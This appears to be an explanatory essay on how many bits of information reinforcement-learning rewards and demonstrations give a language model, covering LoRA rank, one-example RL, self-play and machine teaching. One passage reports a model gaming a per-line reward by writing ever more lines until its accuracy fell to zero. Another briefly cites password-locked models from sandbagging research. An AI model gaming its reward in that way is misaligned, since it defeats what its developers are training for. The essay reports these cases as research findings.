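When a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, a pass has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, and a failure, which was nearly certain, has one of 0.014 bits. The reward therefore conveys an average of 0.08 bits per attempt. If the developer instead shows the model the correct answer, and the model had given that answer a probability of 0.01, the model receives 6.6 bits from that one example.

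| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average bits in the reward | Bits in the correct answer, if the developer shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| one in a million | 0.00002 | 20 |

The last column assumes that each problem has one correct answer. Rewards also convey little information when the model nearly always succeeds, since a 99% success rate gives the same 0.08 bits per attempt as a 1% rate. Each attempt therefore provides very few bits when training only makes a skill more reliable.

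Single rewards can differ greatly in how many bits they convey, which the averages don't show. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that works through the mathematics, includes a reply from an online debate in which Rishabh Agarwal argued that a reward confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than a reward confirming a one-in-ten solution. The formula supports his argument, since it gives 20 bits for the first reward and 3.3 for the second. The average for the one-in-a-million solution is tiny only because the model fails about a million times for each success.

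*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* trained a small neural network to output one secret number between 1 and N. During training, one version received the number itself, and the other received only whether its guess was right.

| N | Bits in the secret number | Episodes when shown the number | Episodes with right-or-wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 19 |
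| 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 129 |
| 500 | 9.0 | 2 | 599 |

The network needed 129 episodes to find one number in a hundred, whereas seven would be enough if every reward carried a whole bit. It needed more because almost every early guess is wrong, and the reward for a guess with a 1% chance of success conveys 0.08 bits on average. At that rate, 129 episodes supply about 10 bits, not far above the 6.6 needed to specify the number. So the binary entropy predicts the result much better than "one bit per episode" does. The experiment has ten random seeds per condition but tests only memorization in a very small network. When its author repeated it with language models and LoRA, only 3 of 120 runs converged, which the author attributes to poorly chosen settings.

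### Why the model's own attempts bring in nothing new

The exchange between Alice and Bob shows why the text of an attempt adds no bits beyond those in the reward, even though an attempt may run to thousands of tokens and training adjusts the probability of every one.

A language model writes by drawing each token at random from its own probabilities. If Alice and Bob have agreed on the random seed, Bob's copy of the model writes the same attempts as Alice's. He lacks only the rewards, so Alice sends him those as a string of passes and fails, compressed according to how likely each was, and he repeats her training step by step. A run of N episodes therefore takes at most N bits to send, however long the attempts are, and fewer if the success rate is far from 50%.

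Counting an attempt's text as if it were a demonstration would give a very different figure. An attempt of 5,000 tokens at half a bit per token has a surprisal of 2,500 bits, but those bits describe the outcomes of random draws that Bob can reproduce himself. The same holds for the common shortcut of letting the model write many attempts and fine-tuning it on the correct ones as if they were demonstrations. *sft v rl* makes this point about examples that a model would produce with probability α. A correct example from an outside expert carries log₂(1/α) bits. If the developer instead searches through about 1/α of the model's attempts to find one, the information per attempt is again no more than a reward would give.

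Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman, derives the limit from the training rule itself. Policy-gradient methods, the family used for most reinforcement learning of language models, calculate

update = advantage × (direction that makes the whole attempt more probable)

The advantage is the attempt's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for the same problem. The direction has one component for every trainable parameter, possibly billions, but it depends only on the model and the attempt. Only the advantage depends on which answers are right. Processing a message cannot add information about its source (the data-processing inequality), so the update carries no more information about the correct answers than the advantage does. The same advantage scales every component, so this limit holds even for a very long gradient, a case some participants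 in the online debate wondered about.

The argument holds only if the attempt contains nothing from outside the model, such as web search results or the output of a program. Bob can't regenerate search results without access to the same pages, and those results could give the model far more information than the final reward.

### From bits per episode to adapter size

Schulman used the estimate to explain why small adapters do so well in reinforcement learning. His team trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could convey at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA adapter has about 3 million parameters. He applied the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for 5.3 million episodes. Its rewards would fit into about 660 kilobytes, and he predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce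 the result.

The experiments fit the prediction. On MATH and GSM8K, adapters of every rank down to 1 reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning, provided each had a well-chosen learning rate. The team used Llama because Qwen's pretraining had already included mathematical data, which would have obscured what reinforcement learning contributed. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave the same result, and models with small adapters also learned to backtrack and check their work. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, however, low-rank adapters eventually fell behind full fine-tuning, presumably because they had run out of capacity.

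But these results show only that 3 million parameters were enough. They would look the same if the run had conveyed 30,000 bits, or 3 million. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, tried to test directly whether an adapter's size has to match the information in the rewards. If it does, richer rewards should need higher ranks. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B with three kinds of reward, at ranks from 1 to 256 and with full fine-tuning, for 54 runs in all. The rank needed did not rise with richer rewards. With a pass-or-fail reward, a rank-1 adapter scored 55.0% on held-out MATH problems and full fine-tuning scored 55.3%, up from 37.5% before training. With a reward on every token, supplied by a stronger model, the scores were 42.7% and 42.0%.

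Gernitis concludes that training dynamics, rather than the information in the reward, determine how large an adapter has to be, but the evidence is weak. Each run lasted 100 steps of 16 attempts, so the pass-or-fail version conveyed at most 1,600 bits, and even the token-level version may not have conveyed enough to fill the capacity of an adapter with roughly a million parameters. With 100 test problems, a single score also has a standard error of about 5 points. The result does show that a small adapter's success is little evidence of how many bits the rewards carried.

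*Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) summarizes a closely related argument by Yingru Li, who treats the gradient as a channel with limited bandwidth. When training reduces all the rewards in an attempt to one number, that number limits how much information the gradient can carry, and adding parameters or computing power does not raise the limit. Li proposes calculating a separate advantage for each step of the attempt, which raises the limit to the entropy of the rewards but requires a way to decide which step deserves the credit.

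In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per token. He estimates that for most of pretraining, each token of text offers the model about 3 bits. He also gets about 3 by dividing the storage in GPT-4's weights by the number of tokens it probably trained on. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single reward worth at most one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take an agent a million tokens, the rate is less than one bit per million tokens. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

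Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, so a method with a higher limit need not teach more, and that much of the information in internet text is of little use. He guesses that reinforcement learning deepens the skills it targets but produces fewer unplanned ones than pretraining did. The total number of bits matters more than the rate per token when judging whether training taught a skill or only elicited it. A run that collects one bit per million tokens can still supply millions of bits if it goes on long enough, and 5.3 million bits is more than a hundred times the size of the unknown language's 40,000-bit vocabulary.

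### Several attempts at the same problem

In practice even one bit per episode is generous, because attempts at the same problem overlap. Suppose 32 attempts at a problem end in M different answers. Attempts with the same answer get the same reward, and at most one of the M answers is right, so the 32 rewards can form only M + 1 patterns. *sft v rl* therefore limits the information from a problem to

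log₂ (M + 1) bits

With 32 attempts, the limit is about 5 bits, not 32, which lowers the limit for Schulman's MATH run from 320,000 bits to about 50,000. The rewards usually carry far less than even this. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a model had no idea which was right and tried eight different ones, the limit would be 3.2 bits, but the rewards would carry only 0.09 bits on average, because all eight would nearly always be wrong.

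GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, compares attempts within a group by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. This makes training less noisy, but it cannot add information about the answers beyond what the rewards contain.

Repeating the same problems adds even less. Once Alice has told Bob the right answer to a problem, he can grade every later attempt himself. So a run can never convey more information than its grader contains, whether the grader is an answer key or a set of program tests. The tightest limit is therefore the smaller of the total entropy of the rewards and the length of the grader in bits. When the answer key is short and the run is long, the key's length is much smaller than the entropy.

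### Denser rewards

The limit of one bit per attempt comes from rewarding only the final result. Susan Zhang made this objection in the debate that *sft v rl* records, and the post proves the general version, that an attempt can carry up to T bits if the developer marks each of its T tokens right or wrong. An attempt carries the full T bits when the secret is a string of T coin flips, the model guesses each one, and the developer marks each guess, because the marks reveal the whole string. Schulman likewise says that the one-bit figure may apply only to policy gradients, since a system that learns to predict its surroundings could learn more from each episode.

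Written feedback can convey even more bits. *STRIDE* (2026) explains that a solution that goes wrong in its second line and one that makes a small mistake in its last line both receive a reward of 0, which doesn't show the model where or why it failed. A 50-token comment at 2 bits per token would carry about 100 bits.

However, a reward that can carry more bits doesn't always teach a model more. In another version of the secret-number experiment, the reward depended on how close the guess was. The distance from one guess is enough in principle to narrow the secret to at most two numbers, but the network took 7,004 episodes to converge when N was 10 and had not converged after 10,000 when N was 100 or 500. The author thinks it settled on guesses that earned partial credit. Gernitis used a separate model to score each line of a solution. Accuracy climbed to between 46% and 51% and then fell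 to zero, because the model being trained earned more reward by writing more lines, until it ran out of space before giving an answer. Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score, even one with 32 bits of precision.

With denser rewards, an evaluator can no longer expect a low bit count just because the training was reinforcement learning. In Gernitis's setup, 1,600 attempts of up to 1,536 tokens could contain about 2.5 million scored tokens. A stronger model assigns the scores, so the training passes on some of that model's knowledge, much as demonstrations would, and the bit count has to include all of that transferred knowledge.

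### Why so few bits can change so much

Reinforcement learning often improves a model quickly despite giving it little information, partly because a pass-or-fail reward is entirely about whether the answer is right. In a demonstration, most of the surprisal comes from wording, notation and the order of the steps, which a model trained on the text has to fit even though they hardly affect whether the answer is right.

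A strong starting model also needs very little information. Choosing one of 1,024 known skills takes 10 bits. If a model tries the right one 10% of the time, each reward carries 0.47 bits, so a couple of dozen attempts could in principle supply the 10 bits. Real training is less efficient, but hundreds or thousands of attempts allow for that.

By the same arithmetic, reinforcement learning fails when the model almost never succeeds. Each unknown word in the earlier vocabulary example takes 20 bits, so a guess is right about one time in a million, and the model would need about a million attempts to learn one word. If it never succeeds, it learns nothing, as Schulman points out. Greenblatt and colleagues observed this with password-locked models that almost never solved a problem on their own. So successful training on pass-or-fail rewards is some evidence that the model could already do the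 task occasionally. This evidence is weaker if the developer began with easy problems and made them harder as the model improved, because the model may have been unable to do the final task at the start.

### One training problem, two million episodes

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a 500-problem test, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same MATH500 score.

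Training on "one example" here means attempting the same problem many times, not seeing one demonstration. At every training step, the researchers copied the problem 128 times and sampled eight responses to each copy, so the model made 1,024 attempts per step. Training on one of the problems gave its best MATH500 score after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could have conveyed about 1.9 million bits.

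The answer key gives a much smaller upper limit, because Bob can grade all 1.9 million attempts once he knows the answer. That problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the dataset's answer is 12.8. Before training, the model gave 12.7 or 12.70, which are more accurate, in 57.8% of its attempts and exactly 12.8 in 6.3%, so the dataset's answer carries about 4 bits.

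Alice also has to tell Bob which problem to use. The researchers ranked the 1,209 problems by how much the model's success on each had varied during an earlier training run. Choosing one from the list adds at most about 10 bits, however much computation went into the choice. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that a choice among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, although one bit can make a large difference to the score if it selects a good model over a bad one. If Bob doesn't have the problems, Alice also has to send the text, which takes perhaps a few hundred bits. The total is still thousands of times smaller than 1.9 million bits.

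Wang and colleagues also changed the answer that earned a reward, and in one run removed the reward. Most runs included an entropy bonus, a term that encourages the model to vary its output.

| Answer that earned the reward | Best score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
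| 929725, which the model never gives | 64.4% |
| No reward, only the entropy bonus | 63.4% |

Training with the impossible answer raised the score by 28 points, even though a reward that never comes carries no information. Training with the correct answer raised it only about 10 points more. Much of the 28-point gain seems to come from correcting the format of the model's responses. Before training, the model's response to one test problem repeated the question and then the word "Highlight" several times, and never reached an answer. Wang and colleagues say that format correction explains most of the gain for some training problems and a similarly large part of the gain from the full dataset, though the sail problem added something beyond format correction. Since they report the best checkpoint for each benchmark, all these scores are probably slightly too high.

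So the low bit count fits the view that most of this gain came from ability the model already had. In another run, training accuracy on a geometry problem was close to 100% before step 100, and its rewards carried almost no information after that. The average test score still rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. That gain must have come from the entropy bonus and further practice, not from new information.

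*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the approach to other subjects. Training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and a synthetic problem that combined several subjects did better than any single natural one. More of the information is then in the problem itself, because someone who writes a problem to cover many skills puts knowledge into the text that the answer key, which is only a few bits, doesn't contain.

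Other work attributes most of the effect of reinforcement learning to a few choices. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Training raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and making the untrained model start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Naming one token takes at most about 17 bits, so this part of the skill was already latent in the untrained model.

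Zhang and colleagues then let the untrained model write the response but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. That happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The untrained model could write the other 96% itself, which is good evidence that it knew much of the mathematics, but this doesn't bound what training taught. The responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model, which had read the problem, chose around 250 tokens in each. At up to 17 bits each, those choices could carry thousands of bits per problem.

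### When few bits build a new skill

A model can learn a skill from few reward bits even if the skill was not latent in it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned to play Go far better than any human, using only the rules and games against itself. The rules of Go fit into a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits. Alice could send Bob those rules, the training procedure and a random seed, and Bob could play all the games and work out who won each, so she would not have to send any results. Bob would end up with a superhuman player, although the network he started with had random weights and no latent skill at Go.

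Counting one bit per game would instead overstate the outside information, giving millions of bits for millions of games. Self-play also avoids the problem of rare success. A player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games at any level of skill, so each result carries close to one bit for a learner that cannot work it out in advance.

Ordinary information theory has trouble expressing what the games add. The rules fully determine the best move in every position, so an observer with unlimited computing power who knows the rules already knows everything that self-play could reveal. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with this by limiting the observer. They fix a set V of prediction rules that the observer can run, for example every rule that a network of a certain size could apply in one pass. The usable information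 that X gives about Y is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the average surprisal of Y under the best rule in V that doesn't use X, and H_V(Y | X) is the same for the best rule that does. If V contains every possible rule, this is the ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, some information that X contains can be out of reach.

An encrypted message determines the original text, so for an observer with unlimited computing power it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original. For anyone who can't break the code, it contains almost no usable information. Decrypting the message makes the information usable without adding anything. Computation can therefore create usable information, which means the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure for choosing training data. It counts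 only the structure that a learner with limited computing power can pick up, and leaves out what looks random to that learner, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

Suppose a Go position has 200 legal moves, and a network given only the rules assigns each the same probability of being best. The best move then has a surprisal of 7.6 bits. If self-play raises that move's probability to one half, its surprisal falls to 1 bit. Training has made 6.6 bits usable at this position, and it does the same at a vast number of others, with no outside information except the rules.

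The same thing could happen in a language model wherever a program can check the results. Proof checkers and tests of whether code runs faster are both fixed programs. A developer could let a model set itself problems and check its answers with them for months, and the bits from outside would hardly increase. So a low count doesn't show that the model could already do mathematics or write fast code before training. It does show that the model didn't learn arbitrary facts from the rewards, because no amount of computation can work out the vocabulary of an unknown language or the seven-digit identifier of a medical term from the rules of a game.

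To argue that a derivable skill was latent, an evaluator therefore needs to measure computation as well as bits. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on the number-theory problem that took the fewest steps brought the MATH500 score to 64.0% after 20 steps, or about 20,000 attempts. A run this short, with so few bits, leaves little room for building a skill from scratch. The run of 1.9 million attempts is harder to interpret, even though its answer key held only 4 bits, because computation could have contributed part of its additional gain.

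This problem affects a limit on trained parameters much less. To use the strategies it discovers in self-play without repeating the search, the model has to store them, and a 208-bit update like TinyLoRA's can't hold many, however long the training runs.

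## How a few detailed demonstrations can teach an algorithm

A few demonstrations can teach a model a procedure it has never seen if they include every intermediate step. Demonstrations that give only final answers leave the model to infer the procedure, as does a pass-or-fail reward, which shows only whether an attempt was right.

### The same rule as answers and as steps

Consider an invented rule that turns a string of digits into one digit, a little like the check digit on a bank card. Start with a running digit of 5. For each digit of the string, from left to right, multiply the running digit by 3, add the digit, add 7, and keep only the last digit of the result. The final running digit is the answer. The string 4072 gives 6:

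| Digit read | Calculation | Running digit |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 5 |
| 4 | 3 × 5 + 4 + 7 = 26 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 × 6 + 0 + 7 = 25 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 × 5 + 7 + 7 = 29 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 × 9 + 2 + 7 = 36 | 6 |

Suppose the model has learned the form of the rule but not the starting digit, the multiplier or the constant to add. Each could be any digit from 0 to 9, so there are 1,000 candidate rules, and identifying the right one takes about 10 bits.

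If the training examples contain only strings and answers, the first example, 4072 → 6, carries log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits and leaves 100 candidates. The second, 4082 → 9, differs only in its third digit, which is one higher. Raising that digit by 1 raises the answer by the multiplier, so the multiplier must be 3. The second example also carries 3.3 bits and leaves ten candidates, which all start at 5 and multiply by 3 but add different constants.

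More four-digit examples can't separate these ten candidates, because all ten give the same answer on every four-digit string. Over four steps, the constant enters the total 27 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 40 times, and 40 times any digit ends in 0. On five-digit strings it enters 121 times, so the ten candidates give ten different answers. A model that had learned the wrong constant would score 100% on four-digit strings and 0% on five-digit ones.

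If the first demonstration also lists the running digits, 5, 6, 5, 9, 6, the first 5 gives the starting digit and leaves 100 possible combinations of multiplier and constant. The 6 reduces these to ten, and the next 5 reduces them to one. Those three digits carry 10 bits in total. The last two add no information, because the model can now work them out.

| What the model sees | New bits | Candidates left |
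|---|---|---|
| 4072 → 6 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 4082 → 9 as well | 3.3 | 10 |
| all other four-digit strings with their answers | 0 | 10 |
| only 4072, but with its running digits | 10 | 1 |

A well-chosen five-digit answer, 40726 → 1, would also have determined the constant. Three answers can therefore supply the same 10 bits as one trace. The rule requires the same information either way, but the trace puts all of it into one example, so the learner doesn't have to infer hidden steps from their result.

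Identifying one of 1,000 known candidates is close to selecting a latent skill, but a trace can also teach something new. Suppose the model knows the starting digit and knows that each step looks up the next running digit in a table, but doesn't know the table's entries. The table has 100 entries, one for every pair of running digit and input digit. If someone fills it in at random, it takes 332 bits to specify, and the starting model can't already know it. Each step of a trace reveals one entry. If the steps fall evenly over the table, about 520 steps reveal every entry, so a single demonstration on a 520-digit string could teach the whole table. Each answer supplies at most 3.3 bits, so learning the table from answers alone would take at least 100 examples, and probably far more.

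### Choosing the examples

The two answers above worked well because the strings 4072 and 4082 differ in only one digit. Random strings rule out wrong rules more slowly. For example, the rule "start at 5, multiply by 8, add 2" also gives 6 for 4072, and it agrees with the true rule on half of all four-digit strings, so each random example has only an even chance of ruling it out.

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows a rule should choose examples for a learner. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure the difficulty with the teaching dimension. For each rule c in a class C, they find the smallest set of labelled examples that fits c and no other rule in the class. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets:

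teaching dimension of C = max over c in C of (fewest examples that only c fits)

The standard example is a threshold on a finite line. Take positions 1 to 1,000 and a rule that answers "no" below some position and "yes" from there on. If the threshold is 9, a "no" at 8 and a "yes" at 9 rule out every other threshold, so the teaching dimension is 2, however long the line. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) uses this same pair of points. Someone drawing positions at random would need about 1,500 draws on average to hit both 8 and 9. The line has to be finite because no finite set of examples can single out one threshold among a continuous range, as *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) notes.

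With a continuous range, a teacher can still bring the learner as close to the right answer as required. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of locating a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. The learner needs about 1,000 examples if they are random, about 10 if it picks them itself by repeatedly halving the range, and 2 if a teacher picks them.

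Picking one threshold out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Two yes/no labels can supply them because the teacher chose a pair of labels that would surprise the learner. If all thresholds are equally likely, a "no" at position 8 has a probability of 0.992 and carries 0.01 bits. A "yes" at 9 then has a probability of 1 in 992 and carries 9.95 bits, which brings the total to about 10.

Zhu and colleagues describe machine teaching as coding, in which the teacher writes a message and the learning algorithm decodes it. The same examples can teach different things to different learners. One point on a line through the origin teaches the line's slope to a learner that uses ordinary least squares. A learner that shrinks its estimates towards zero gets the wrong slope from that point, so the teacher has to move the point off the line to compensate.

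Under the coding view, a teacher and learner could also cheat by agreeing that the first example's position is the threshold, so that one example would be enough. Goldman and Kearns rule out such agreements by requiring the examples to work for every learner that fits its training data.

Some simple rules are very hard to teach under this definition. Suppose the candidates are one rule that accepts all 10,000 four-digit strings and 10,000 others that each reject a different string. One example, the rejected string, is enough to teach any of the others, but teaching the rule that accepts everything takes all 10,000 strings, because each example rules out only one alternative. Goldman and Kearns use this construction to show that a teaching dimension can be as large as the number of rules minus one. Real learners avoid this problem by favouring simple rules, so part of what they learn comes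 from that preference and not from the examples.

### Measuring what the steps add

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, offer a measure of how much intermediate steps help. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written steps before an answer.) They compare two rules by the chance that both produce the same steps and the same answer on a random input:

information per example = −log₂ (probability that steps and answer both agree)

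The rival rule, which multiplies by 8 and adds 2, gives the same answer as the true rule on half of four-digit strings, so an answer alone supplies 1 bit towards telling them apart. The full trace, which includes the running digits, matches only when the first three digits are all odd, which happens one time in eight. A trace therefore supplies 3 bits, and traces rule out this rival three times as fast as answers alone.

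The number of examples a learner needs depends on which rival rule is hardest to tell apart from the true one, among rivals that get more than a share ε of answers wrong. Altabaa and colleagues show that when examples contain only answers, this number grows as the complexity of the class of rules divided by ε. When examples also include the steps, the complexity is divided instead by the information each example gives for telling the hardest rival from the true rule. That information can be much larger than ε, so the learner can need far fewer examples. They simulated learning on finite automata, simple machines that, like the digit rule, update a state as they read each symbol. The simulated learners needed close to the predicted number of examples. But the prediction is for the number of examples, not tokens, and a trace with many steps can be much longer than the answer.

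### Teaching addition to a network with random weights

Experiments with real networks showed the same trade-off. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. The model started with random weights, so it had no latent skill for training to bring out.

The training examples came in four formats. The plain format was "128+367=495". The second reversed the answer's digits, giving 594. The other two were scratchpads, which show the intermediate calculations. They were largely borrowed from earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Nye and colleagues on training models to write down such steps. The simplified scratchpad gave each column's digit and carry. The detailed one also restated the digits still to be added and wrote out every small sum.

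| Format | Examples to learn addition | Tokens per example | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | just over 85% accuracy even with 10,000 | 13 | 130,000 |
| Reversed answer | about 2,500 | 15 | about 37,500 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

Detailed scratchpads needed less than half as many examples as reversed answers but about seven times as many tokens, so whether they are efficient depends on whether one counts examples or tokens. (Lee and colleagues elsewhere say that the reversed format needed more than 4,000 examples, which would be 60,000 tokens and still the smallest total.)

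A shortage of bits can't explain why the network got about one sum in eight wrong with the plain format. The sum of two numbers below 1,000 holds up to 11 bits, so 10,000 answers could supply about 110,000. Column addition needs a table of 200 entries, which gives the resulting digit and carry for every pair of digits, with or without an incoming carry. Even an arbitrary table of that size takes only about 860 bits.

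The reversed format supplied the same answers with their digits in the opposite order. When the model writes the leading digit first, it has to account for every digit of both numbers, because a carry can come from the far right. When it writes the last digit first, each step needs only two digits and a carry. Reversing the answers added no information about addition, but the model then succeeded where it had failed before. A bit count shows whether the data could have specified a skill, but the learner may still fail to extract it.

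The quality of the steps mattered too. For subtraction, a detailed scratchpad that began by working out which number was larger did considerably worse than one that subtracted digit by digit and corrected the result at the end, mostly because the model misjudged which number was larger. Scratchpads also helped less with sines and square roots, where a single step can require a division or a power that is about as hard as the original problem.

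Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3, a much larger pretrained model, on 1,000 addition examples each.

| GPT-3 version | Before | Plain | Simplified scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 2% | 34% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Curie | 0% | 1.4% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Ada | 0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |

The network with random weights learned addition from 1,000 detailed examples, so these examples contain enough information to teach addition from scratch. Ada's jump from 0% to 99.8% after 1,000 examples is therefore no evidence that it could already add. Its pretraining surely helped, though, since it trained for only four passes.

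### Few long examples or many short ones

A fair comparison between long and short examples holds the total number of tokens fixed. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) prove that the length of the training strings matters too. For a simplified kind of transformer (the architecture of current language models), there is a length C such that any two models that agree on all strings up to length C agree on every string. Training on shorter strings can leave several models that differ only on longer ones, as the ten constants did in the digit rule. The running digit shows the same pattern, although the proof doesn't cover it because it applies only to rules that never return to an earlier state.

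For random training strings of length K over an alphabet of s symbols, their bound on the error is proportional to

1 ÷ (N × a)

where N is the number of strings and a is the chance of at least C successes in K tries, each with probability 1/s. With two symbols and C = 10, a is 1 in 1,024 for strings of length 10 and 0.59 for strings of length 20. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings in the bound about 600-fold and the total tokens about 300-fold. Doubling it again, to 40, raises a only to nearly 1. That needs 1.7 times fewer strings but costs more tokens overall. Length is valuable until the strings show everything the rule does, and after that more examples are better. Their experiments support the prediction that longer strings can use tokens much more efficiently.

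Longer demonstrations don't help if they show nothing new. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) tested six models with demonstrations in the prompt and no fine-tuning, under a fixed token budget. On Beat the AI, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the shortest demonstrations worked best for all six models. One Qwen model's score rose from 56.4 to 67.9 with 51 short demonstrations, and rose less with fewer, longer ones. In reading comprehension, a longer demonstration probably contains a longer passage rather than more steps of a method.

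Richer examples can also work better than a larger number of simpler ones. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on short texts, each written to demonstrate certain language skills, such as rhetorical devices. The model learned to combine skills better from 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which combined three skills, than from about 10,000 texts with one or two skills each. After training on texts with up to three skills, it also got better at combining skills that were absent from the training texts. Each skill has its own Wikipedia entry, so most of them probably appeared in the model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning gave the model practice in combining them, and it is unclear whether that is teaching or eliciting.

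*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) counts tokens directly. It trains models on written traces of two standard search methods: breadth-first search, which checks all options at one level before going deeper, and depth-first search, which follows one option as far as it goes. Its smallest training set has 10,000 traces totaling 22.9 million tokens, or about 2,300 per trace. A model trained on both methods solved 92.2% of 500 medium-difficulty problems after about 300 million tokens of training, including repeats. A solution counted only if both the search and the final plan were valid.

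### Wording, and steps without the rule

Most of a demonstration's surprisal usually comes from its wording, so the total overstates how much it teaches. Suppose 100 people each write out one trace of the digit rule in their own words. Each trace has 30 bits of phrasing that no model could predict, and the rule adds 10 bits to the first trace only. The EDL counts only the 10 bits that come from the rule, out of 3,010 in total. If one person wrote all 100 traces, the EDL would also include what the model learned about that person's habits, such as a favourite opening phrase.

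In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the digits and carries in the simplified scratchpads with random ones but kept the final answers correct. The three random digits and three random carries add about 13 bits of surprisal to each example but do not help the network learn addition, so surprisal can be a poor guide to usefulness. The network needed more examples than it did with correct steps, so it had been using the content of the correct steps and not just the extra space to write. With enough examples, it still learned to add perfectly, apparently by ignoring the random steps.

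A model can also learn to write steps without learning the rule. In the trace of 4072, the running digit after the first step is 6, and so is the answer. A learner that copied that digit into the answer would fit the demonstration perfectly. It would get 4082 wrong, because that trace runs 5, 6, 5, 0, 9. One trace was enough to identify the digit rule only because the 1,000 candidates didn't include copying.

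An addition network made a less obvious mistake after training on detailed scratchpads for up to three digits. Given 8465 + 3541, it dropped a digit from each number, writing that 8465 "has 3 digits", and then worked through the shorter sum in the correct format. When Lee and colleagues supplied every intermediate step and asked only for the final answer, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006. Separately, they left 500 of the possible numbers out of the training data, and a network trained on reversed answers still added those numbers with 100% accuracy. It had learned a procedure, not just memorized sums, but the procedure worked only for numbers of familiar lengths.

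### *s1* and *LIMO* counted in tokens

If the solutions in both datasets average 5,000 tokens, as assumed earlier for *LIMO*, the 1,000 solutions in *s1* would contain 5 million tokens. That is about 18 times as many as in the detailed examples that taught addition to a network with random weights. The 817 solutions in *LIMO* would contain about 4 million tokens, and the total can't exceed 13.4 million because each solution is limited to 16,384 tokens. The number of bits depends on the starting model's loss, and if that averaged between 0.2 and 1 bit per token, *s1* would have supplied between one and five million bits.

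Even one million bits can carry a lot of instruction. Each solution shows which method to try, how to carry it out, and often how to check it, and several hundred solutions could cover much of what competition problems require. This reading also fits the *LIMO* control, since the older Qwen model may not have known enough mathematics to follow the solutions.

The other reading is that the models could already do most of the mathematics, and the solutions taught them to work longer and check their answers. An automatic grader marked nearly half of the *s1* solutions wrong, yet the model still improved, which is easier to explain if it learned a way of working. Other training runs support this reading. Updates of 208 bits closed about two thirds of the gap on a set of mathematics benchmarks for a smaller Qwen model, and training on 29 reasoning traces brought out substantial reasoning in the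 same 32-billion-parameter model that *s1* and *LIMO* used. But at 5,000 tokens per trace and half a bit per token, 29 traces still hold about 70,000 bits, so only the 208-bit result rules out teaching a large skill, and that run used reinforcement learning and started from a different model.

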